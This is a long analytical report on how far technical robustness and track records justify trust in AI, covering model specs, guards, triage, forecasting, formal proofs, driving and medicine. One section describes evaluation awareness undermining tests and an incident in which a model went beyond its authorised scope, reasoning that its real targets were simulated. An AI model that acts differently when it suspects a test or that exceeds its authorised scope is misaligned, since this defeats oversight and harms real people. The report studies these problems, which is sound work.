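OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and explains the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI considers the first value the foundation. Under it, a model should serve what people value, and their instructions are usually the clearest sign of what they value.

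If instructions are evidence of what people value, a model should usually follow them, because people tend to know what they want better than the model does. But that evidence can be incomplete or misleading. OpenAI wants models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's limits on this judgement. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little help in cases people didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the person might respond to relevant facts or to consequences they have overlooked. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. It shouldn't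 treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

For pump 4, this would mean telling the supervisor that a tightened seal won't last, then having the crew tighten it if the supervisor still wants that. The stream is different because the supervisor can't accept the harm on the neighbours' behalf.

Mowshowitz likes the discussion of letter and spirit but complains that many of the new examples are too easy because several considerations all support the same answer. The complaint is fair, since almost any sensible guidance would stop the assistant from switching off the alarms. Guidance is more useful if it helps when the tanker can't come until noon and leaving a pump off all morning will flood someone's basement. Mowshowitz also regrets that users can now explicitly override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, though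 this may change little in practice.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims

An assistant that has always repaired leaks properly may be acting on what its supervisors intend, or it may be doing whatever earns their approval, which has so far meant repairing leaks properly. Its record would be the same either way until it faced a case in which hiding a leak would earn as much approval as repairing it. Engineers can create such cases as tests, but these work less well if the assistant recognises them.

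Models increasingly recognize that they might be being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently as a result.

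The figure still matters because it affects how many tests engineers need to catch a model that misbehaves. Suppose a model behaves well when it suspects a test and badly whenever it doesn't. If it never suspected a test, a single one would expose it. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, it would pass n independent tests with probability 0.96ⁿ, and engineers would need 74 tests to bring that below 5%. If it always suspected a test, no number of tests would be enough. A real model might also behave badly only in rare circumstances, which would make it even harder to catch.

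Anthropic measures test awareness by checking a model's internal states for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a 2026 forum post, the pseudonymous writer cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the good results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

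The direction matters because a model that suspects a test may behave worse. AISI observes that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and that in recent incidents, including one in its own testing, agents did not. In that incident, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

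Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So neither its reasoning nor its answers show conclusively what it was aiming at. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real. OpenAI's new Spec addresses the same problem by telling models to treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

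Outside reviewers have had to assess models despite this uncertainty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

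Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm from a model, but it is almost no evidence of what the model would do if it could do more. The maintenance assistant can't open the wrong valve if it can't operate the valves. Once engineers connect it to them, they need to know whether it would, and they can't learn that from its clean record before the connection.

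## Does technical robustness suffice?

The maintenance assistant's clean record shows only that it met its specification. A general argument that technical robustness isn't enough for trustworthiness starts from the same point:

1. Engineers measure robustness, reliability and resilience against a specification.
2. In open settings, no specification captures the whole situation or everything people want.
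3. So a system can meet every measure and steadily do the wrong thing.
4. Trustworthiness concerns the purpose people actually have.
5. Nothing outside the AI, such as people, guards or restricted use, makes up the difference.

Premise 3 follows from the two before it, since a system can go wrong on whatever the specification leaves out. Premises 3 and 4 together imply that people may not be justified in relying on a technically robust system. But premises 1 to 4 prove only that robustness is insufficient, not that the AI itself must supply what is missing.

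Suppose an AI that sets a pump's speed sometimes misreads its orders, but a mechanical governor keeps the pump below the speed at which pipes burst. The governor is a guard, a simpler and separately checked component that limits the AI's effects. Operators can rely on the pump not to burst a pipe even when the AI misreads its orders. Anyone who claims that the AI itself must be semantically correct needs premise 5 to rule out such cases.

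The word "can" in premise 3 looks too weak for the argument. Bridges can collapse, and people still justifiably drive over them. The argument needs the stronger claim that the measures would look the same whether or not the system was doing the wrong thing. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence of a room's temperature, even if the room is at 20 degrees. Likewise, if the assistant's specification is to match and summarise documents, 30,000 queries without a failure are no evidence that the documents are current.

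### Counting wrong meaning as failure

Reliability engineers can object to premise 1 that they need not use such a narrow specification. Mishra et al. and Pan et al. define failure broadly. Under their definitions, an assistant that returns superseded procedures is unreliable, so robustness seems to suffice after all.

Defining reliability broadly is a good answer to the claim that reliability engineering is the wrong discipline for AI, because the statistics work just as well when engineers count misreadings instead of crashes. But anyone who uses the broad definition also accepts that a trustworthy system must interpret its situation and task correctly. Under that definition, reliability suffices only because it includes correct interpretation.

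The broad definition also makes failures harder for engineers to recognise. A server log records a crash, but someone has to know which procedure is in force before they can count the use of a superseded one as a failure. Pan and colleagues partly solve this with a rule they call information quality. An agent should keep what it has only encountered separate from what it has verified, and treat neither as permission to act. The assistant would then have to mark a procedure as unverified until it had checked the manufacturer's register.

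This works for questions that someone has thought to ask. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like an untrusted account's. The comparison is sensible, but junior operators also use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions, and premise 2 is about those gaps.

### Tasks that a specification can cover

Premise 2 applies only to open settings, and some tasks are closed. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace, or "geofence". The specification needs only the boundary and the aircraft's position. Designers can also close a task, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track so that it doesn't have to interpret traffic.

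Other tasks are closed because software can check the result. If an AI produces a plan and a well-tested verification tool confirms that it meets the requirements, Bloomfield and Rushby see no need to ask how the AI produced it. They add that a tool may be unable to check a sufficiently original design, as an aerodynamic simulator might be unable to check a lopsided aeroplane.

They also describe systems in which a language model translates informal requirements into a formal language and revises the translation until it passes a verification tool. The tool can find contradictions in the translation, but it can't check whether it matches what the person wanted. So even a complete check of the formal version can miss part of the original task.

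Whether a task is closed also depends on its purpose. The geofence protects people outside the airspace, but an aircraft meant to deliver medicine to a particular house could stay inside the boundary and still deliver it to the wrong address.

### Purposes and contracts

Premise 4 rests on a distinction that Michael Fisher of the University of Manchester drew in a 2024 talk. Belle, Chockler and colleagues, in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, summarise it as the difference between reliability ("does it work?") and beneficiality ("is it working for our benefit?"). People also use the same system for different purposes, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats even reliability as varying with the user.

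A supplier could reject premise 4 and say that a system only has to do what it was sold to do. This position has a respectable philosophical basis in an account by Jacovi and colleagues, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. The account begins with trust between people, in which one person expects another to look after their interests and is willing to risk being let down. Contractual trust adds the expectation that the other party will keep to a particular contract, which must be explicit when that party is an AI.

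Bloomfield and Rushby turn this into an engineering task by treating the contract as the system's requirements and a breach as a hazard. They compare it with the trust people place in a postal service. People who hand it a letter rely on rules, management and law, and don't need the service to care about the letter, whereas people who ask a friend to post one rely on knowing the friend's character.

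On this view, trustworthiness is always relative to a set of contracts, and a system may fulfil some and not others. The maintenance assistant fulfilled its contract to find and summarise documents. The technician relied on it for safe instructions, which no contract covered, so the supplier might say the mistake was the technician's.

The contract account is useful because it requires suppliers to state what they are promising, but it doesn't refute premise 4. People can justifiably rely on a contract only for purposes it covers, so they still have to compare it with what they need. If the supplier extends the contract to "the procedure now in force", the assistant has to get the facts right to fulfil it. Contracts are also much harder to write for general-purpose tools. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when a language model is asked to rewrite a text, a guard on the model may be unable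 to detect whether the user is a non-native speaker or a plagiarist.

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) describes trustworthiness as a profile of capabilities that a system must maintain to function correctly in its context. Ferrario uses these profiles to decide when two AI systems count as the same. They must perform the same function and meet the same trustworthiness criteria at compatible levels. A retrained model can therefore be the same system even though its parameters have changed. This account depends heavily on what people include in the profile.

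### Two triage systems with the same record

Suppose a hospital tests two triage systems on the same 20,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are seriously ill. Both systems flag the same 990 seriously ill patients and nobody else. They have had the same outages and recovered equally quickly. Neither changes its answers when engineers add typing errors to the notes or vary the vital signs within measurement error.

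One system responds to signs of the illness, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, while the other flags two-page admission forms. Nurses on the ward use the two-page form for patients who look seriously ill and a one-page form for everyone else.

Then the hospital moves all patients to a one-page form. The illness-based system works as before, but the form-based system flags nobody. It misses every seriously ill patient, though it is still right about 95% of patients because most aren't seriously ill.

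Before the change, Ferrario's criteria would count these as the same system if the profile listed only accuracy, uptime and stability. The hospital could tell them apart by also requiring the system to respond to signs of illness, but it would then need a way to test whether it does.

A defender of robustness can rightly say that the engineers should have tested different forms, but the engineers would have needed a reason to pick the form out of everything else that might vary. If 30 features of the form and the ward could each take two values, there would be more than a billion combinations. Engineers have to use their knowledge of which features ought to matter to a patient's priority to choose which combinations to test.

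Even the system that depends on the form, rather than on the illness, could be safe to use in that ward if the hospital knew about this dependence and kept the form unchanged. But the hospital would have little reason to buy it, since the nurses would already have done the triage.

It also doesn't show that the form-based system had been wrong about patients all along. If its flag means "seriously ill", both systems were semantically correct about the same 19,990 patients. But the hospital had no reason to expect the next answer to be correct too. Evidence of semantic correctness therefore has to cover the conditions in which people will use the system, which a list of past successes may not do.

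### Whether a long record makes understanding irrelevant

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. One might argue that, similarly, nobody needs to know how an AI system interprets its situation once it has a long enough track record.

The philosophical version of this view is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) test it on an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and a medical AI that gets 990 right. The oncologist says a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the AI says she isn't. A reliabilist would say the AI's answer is better justified. If their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 84% of such disagreements.

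Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the kind of error matters as well as the number. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger is nearly always right about whether a photograph shows a cube, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should shake our confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes, however accurate he is overall.

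Image classifiers have made similar mistakes. In 2014, a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error "strange" if a change that people wouldn't notice, or would consider irrelevant, leads to an answer they would find radically wrong. Some ordinary photographs also produce such errors without deliberate alteration.

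Their argument doesn't quite fit their own cancer case, because eligibility for chemotherapy is a yes-or-no question and they doubt that a mistake can be radical when there are only two answers. The argument fits better when an AI chooses among hundreds of diagnoses and mistakes a brain tumour for meningitis.

Errors can also be weighted by severity. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If the oncologist's 50 errors each do one unit of harm and the AI's 10 errors each do 20, the AI does four times as much harm despite its better score. But the worst errors may be too rare to appear in the record, so nobody knows what average severity to use.

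People make radical errors too. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland airliner shut down the wrong engine after the other one failed, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that smoke had filled the cabin, and on earlier versions of the aircraft the cabin air came from the engine the pilots shut down. The error can be explained, and instructors can warn pilots about it. Knowing why errors happen seems more important than knowing whether they resemble human ones.

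Humphreys suggests accepting only models whose errors never exceed a set limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite set of tests can show that a model stays within the limit for every possible input, and that the rule might exclude an accurate model that makes a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one that makes no such errors.

Engineers can also predict more from a system's failure-free record when they understand its design. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is about even. If they are already 95% confident that the design contains no dangerous faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure. By this reasoning, 10,000 hours of testing could support 100,000 hours of early service, and experience from that service could then support the next stage.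 Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to AI components, because engineers don't understand them well enough to have such confidence beforehand.

Aspirin's record was a good guide because patients' bodies work much the same way from one decade to the next. The form-based triage system would have failed on the day the form changed, even after a perfect record with 20 million patients.

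### Whether it is just wider robustness

If testing more kinds of change would have exposed the form-based system, semantic correctness may just be robustness over a wide enough range of changes. The definition of robustness by target and modifier allows the target to be the match between the system's answer and the patient's condition, instead of the answer itself, and the modifier to be anything that could change in the ward. A system that starts with a correct answer and is robust in this sense will assess every patient correctly.

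But this has the same drawback as the broad definition of failure, because the target now includes a correct answer. Ordinary robustness tests can compare a system's answers with each other, but testing for this target requires comparing them with the patients' actual conditions. The system also has to change its answer when the illness changes, so it can't be uniformly stable, as Hornischer's theorem about category boundaries would suggest.

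Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which stability makes an error harder to find. They imagine a car that continually predicts what its sensors will report and corrects its model of the road whenever a prediction fails. Suppose the car can't detect white trucks against clouds. Its sensors report no truck, so its model predicts none, and the next readings confirm the prediction. Nothing seems wrong until the car hits a truck. Testing under more kinds of cloud won't reveal the problem unless someone has an independent record of where the trucks were. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that robustness "is not the topic we really care about" and that they want assurance of accurate perception.

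Evidence of what users intend must also come from outside the robustness tests. If a technician asks an assistant for the quickest way to restart a pump, engineers can reword the request a thousand times to check whether the answer stays the same, but they have to ask the technician to find out whether it is the answer the technician wanted.

### Guards, people and restricted use

Even if an AI misreads its situation, something else might prevent the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches. Their "trustworthiness" perspective, which uses the word more narrowly than this report does, seeks assurance about the AI components themselves. The dependability perspective trusts those components as little as possible and guards them with simpler ones. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards guarding because they think that critical components must be almost completely understood and that this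 isn't feasible for AI.

This is a serious objection to premise 5. A conventional navigation system can detect that the geofenced aircraft is about to leave its airspace and override the AI. The override works regardless of why the AI chose that course.

But Bloomfield and Rushby themselves point out that many guards need AI for perception. A guard that checks a self-driving car's planned path needs the locations of pedestrians. If it uses the car's own model of the road and that model is missing a pedestrian, it will approve even a path that would hit her. The table summarizes their assessment of the main arrangements.

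| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| AI with no guard | No |
| AI with a conventional guard that does its own simple sensing | Yes, but its interventions may be too crude |
| AI with a conventional guard that uses the AI's model of the world | No, because the model may be wrong |
| The same, but with several different perception systems building one model | Weakly |
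| The same again, with a separate conventional emergency backup | Yes, because of the backup, which should be needed less often |

A simple guard can sometimes act cautiously without identifying what is in front of it. Suppose a car's main system takes an object for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency backup that recognises only "something in the way" will brake, whatever the object is. This approach causes sudden braking and false alarms, and some hazards remain. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but didn't work at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Braking also doesn't help when a robotaxi is blocking an ambulance.

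Adding perception systems helps only if the designers combine them well. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. Their classifications of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. The rules for combining these classifications favoured different sensors at different moments, and the software never correctly predicted her path.

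Formal proofs about decisions have a similar limit. Fisher builds agents with explicit beliefs and intentions, which makes it possible to prove that an agent will never choose to do something bad. Such a proof covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs, so if it falsely believes that the road is empty, driving on may count as a good choice.

People can supply the missing interpretation if they have information the AI lacks. Liu's data on wrong advice suggest that they are a weak substitute without it. Shneiderman would look instead to auditors, regulators and insurers. An auditor could have prevented the form-based triage system's failure by asking what the system responded to. Good oversight of this kind works largely by obtaining evidence about how the system interprets its inputs, so its success doesn't show that such evidence is unnecessary.

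Restricting the system's use is often the simplest remedy. Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use of AI agents to tasks that a person must confirm, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in the field. Bloomfield and Rushby propose narrower operating conditions, each with its own specialised guard, such as radar and emergency braking for a car in dense traffic. The system must then recognise which conditions the car is in. They think this may be easy enough for conventional software, but it is another judgement about the situation.

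Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim. It holds when a guard would have to interpret the same things as the AI and could make the same mistakes. In those cases, people who rely on the system need evidence that the AI itself interprets those things correctly. In other cases, it is enough that a guard, a person or a restriction keeps the consequences of a misinterpretation tolerable.

### Whether anyone can measure it

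*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that parts of semantic correctness can be measured, which partly answers the complaint engineers may make that it is too vague to test and therefore useless as a requirement. In the paper's example, an AI system tells an officer that damage from a burst geyser (a household water heater) is covered when it isn't. The system may have failed to retrieve the exclusion clause, or it may have retrieved the clause and still answered wrongly.

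Context recall and faithfulness help to distinguish these possibilities. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether those passages support the answer.

| Context recall | Faithfulness | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Retrieval failure |
| Adequate | Low | Generation failure |
| Adequate | Adequate | The reference answer or the judge is wrong, so a person investigates |

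The most instructive case is the bottom row, where the maintenance assistant's answer key also contains the superseded procedure. Both measures then look good, and nobody investigates unless they have another reason to think the answer is wrong. The measures help trace known errors, but any mistake in the reference answer carries over into them.

The complaint is partly right, because no single test works for every situation. Engineers can still estimate how often a system's interpretation is correct wherever someone can establish the right answer. The requirement applies even where nobody can. If a purpose depends on correct interpretation and nobody can tell whether a system provides it, the sensible response is to rely on the system less or find a safeguard.

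### A system that understands but isn't robust

The converse case is a triage system that classifies every patient correctly when it is running but is down 10% of the time. If seriously ill patients arrive at random, it will miss about 100 in every 1,000 of them, whereas the form-based system missed only 10 in 1,000 before the form changed.

How bad this is depends on whether the nurses notice. If the screen goes blank, they can do the triage themselves, and the system may still be trustworthy as a source of advice, though not as the only way of finding urgent cases. If it silently drops patients from the list, the nurses may take a missing name as a sign that the patient can wait.

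Suppose instead that the system is always available but easy to attack. If an attacker changes a patient's blood pressure reading before it reaches the system, the system will misinterpret the patient's condition and will no longer be semantically correct. Semantic correctness therefore depends partly on resistance to this kind of attack. But an attacker could also leave the readings alone and reorder the finished list on its way to the ward. The nurses would then treat patients in the wrong order, even though the system had interpreted every patient's condition correctly.

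## How far the argument holds across domains

The form-based triage system had a clean record that hid its dependence on the form, but a clean record is worth more in some fields than in others. Five features of a domain determine how much evidence of semantic correctness people need beyond the record:

- whether people agree on the right answer and can establish it without the AI
- whether the operating envelope is bounded, so that future cases resemble the ones already tested
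- how soon errors come to light
- how much harm an unnoticed error does
- whether someone can check an output before anyone acts on it

If people learn the right answer to every case within days, an ordinary error rate already measures how well the system reads its situation. If the system also operates within a bounded envelope, they can expect a similar rate in future. The more harm an unnoticed error would do, the lower the rate must be and the more certain of it they need to be. A capable checker can make up for the AI's misreadings, which is why premise 5 fails in some domains.

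### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is the strongest case for the view that a measured record can be enough for trust, because forecasters learn within days where a hurricane went and everyone can agree on the answer. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Google DeepMind's model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days. The figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September of the 2026 season. The model's forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones.

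DeepMind's model did well again in October. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models initially predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's from the start predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

Nobody fully understands why Google DeepMind's weather model predicts storms so well. *WeatherNext* (2026) explains that the model learned from global weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms. It uses a grid of 28-kilometre squares, although forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required much finer detail. How it predicts strength on such a coarse grid is an open research question, but people can use the model without knowing the answer, as they did with aspirin.

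People also want forecasts to be consistent. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, had the smallest average track errors but jumped around from one run to the next, while the official forecast shifted steadily east. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. So even in weather forecasting, a more accurate model can be less useful for making decisions.

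This may partly explain a disagreement about which hurricane forecasts are best. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett calls the official forecast for the 2025 season the most skilful and consistent, better than any single model. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times that year. Hogsett's claim could be true of track, strength and consistency taken together, but it is hard to reconcile with the track figures alone.

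### Weather outside the record

An average can also hide a failure on the storm that matters most. Suppose a model's error is 30% lower than the official forecast's for 49 storms but twice as large for the fiftieth, which is unlike any storm before it. If the official forecast's error is the same for all 50, the model's average error is still 27% lower.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for such failures by testing several AI models on heat, cold and wind that broke the local records in the training data, which ran from 1979 to 2017. Most of the AI models beat a leading physics-based model on temperature overall, but all of them did worse than it on the records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit.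 The AI models also tended to be wrong on the same events, so agreement among them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison was unfair. Suppose the local record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42. A model trained to minimise squared error will always forecast the mean, 39, which is below the record, even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model will give something like 36 or 42, so it will sometimes forecast a new record.

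Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. For 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records on land were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to about the same level, but the corrected ensemble still did worse than the AI on other measures of extreme heat.

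This is a convincing answer for heat, but the study covers only one year and one variable. The evidence on hurricanes is less reassuring. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that DeepMind's model forecast storm locations better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and its ensemble didn't represent the uncertainty correctly. They also scored only storms that formed, so their results don't measure how often a model predicts a storm that never forms.

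*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. The paper's own rainfall model did generate storms as extreme as the 96 storm records withheld from its training, which included Hurricane Harvey. But the researchers had set it to produce extreme storms, whereas a forecaster has to predict whether one will occur.

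Forecasters have some protection when a storm is unlike those in the record. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the hurricane center notes that specialists study live aircraft and satellite data to see a storm's structure. They can also compare the AI with physics-based models, which make different kinds of errors. The two kinds of model are only partly independent, because most AI models start from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by physics-based systems, and an error in that estimate would affect both.

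The record therefore justifies relying heavily on the AI model to predict the tracks of hurricanes like those of recent years, but it gives much less support for trusting its forecasts of peak winds in an unprecedented storm.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, software can check an entire argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand, and one for a problem about stacking spheres took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

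The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is the most striking example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking four things:

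1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid.

Software did nearly all the work on the last three. The checks in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, include compiling all 175,187 modules and confirming that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, which matters because Lean had a soundness bug this year. These checkers guard against errors regardless of how the AI found the proof.

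The first check needs people, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on the formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and its formal version might read:

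for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, although it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who knows Lean and mathematics would spot the mistake in two lines. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, is much harder to check because it depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib.

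Sometimes a proof is evidence that the statement is right. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. If those definitions left out a group, the theorem would be false and no valid proof would exist. But a definition could also be too broad. If one entry in the list covered every group, the theorem would be true but worthless, and the checker would accept a proof of it.

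A valid proof can also prove less than the paper's main result. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of the mathematics papers it posted in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" on the front page could easily assume that the main theorem was checked.

Formal proof is therefore the clearest case in which people can rely on an AI's work without evidence about how the AI interprets its task. They still need to read the statement being proved, but that is manageable when the statement is a page long, even if the proof is 17 million lines.

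### Driving

Driverless cars also have a safety record, and by some measures it is very good. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They used police records to estimate how often human drivers crash in the same areas, and adjusted for unreported crashes. Compared with human drivers, the Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse.

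The researchers work for or with Waymo, but the study's design is reasonable. The main weakness is that serious crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 39% to a 99% reduction. Even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

Deaths are harder to assess. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower death rate. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about an even chance of covering 56.7 million miles without one. Waymo has since driven much further than that, but with newer software, so combining the miles assumes that the updates didn't make the cars more dangerous.

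A crash rate also leaves out misreadings that happen to hurt nobody. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past stopped school buses. If a car passes a stopped bus when no child is crossing, its miles still count as crash-free. The mistake is more worrying in software than in a person, because every car running the same version may misread the same scene.

The comparison therefore supports using these cars on the kinds of streets where they have driven, and it may justify preferring them to human drivers there. It doesn't show what they would do in snow, on rural roads, or after a collision as unusual as the Cruise one. For those situations, engineers need tests like those in ISO 21448 of how the car interprets its sensor data, because nobody in the car can be expected to correct it in time.

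### Medicine

Medical AI has achieved impressive results in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in October, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
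| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the very hard cases. But a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist, so the 36% doesn't represent what a hospital achieves. The emergency cases better reflect everyday work, and the AI's lead there is still large.

A simulation can't test whether the system would assess a patient correctly, because in a written case somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant findings. On a ward, the patient may forget to mention a drug, or a nurse may enter a reading in the wrong record. The simulated cases also have known diagnoses, whereas some real patients recover or leave before anyone finds out what was wrong.

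One simpler system performed much worse in a real hospital than its developer had reported. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it raised alerts for 18% of admissions and still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

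Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a likely reason why such a model can look better than it is. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't; guessing would achieve 50%. The model did so 87% of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% with scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Doctors usually order one when they already suspect an infection. The model seems to have relied largely on signs that doctors had already noticed the problem, much like the triage system that relied on the nurses' choice of form.

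Both studies show why a hospital should test a system on its own patients and at the time its advice would be useful. They concern an older and much simpler model than Microsoft's, so they aren't evidence that the new system would fail in the same way.

Medical AI can pass such tests. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report on MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had mammograms. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Breast screening suits this kind of evidence because the images are fairly standard, radiologists can look again at anything suspicious, and a biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks. But a missed cancer may take years to show up, so even here errors can take much longer to discover than correct detections take to confirm.

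### Agents and robots in critical systems

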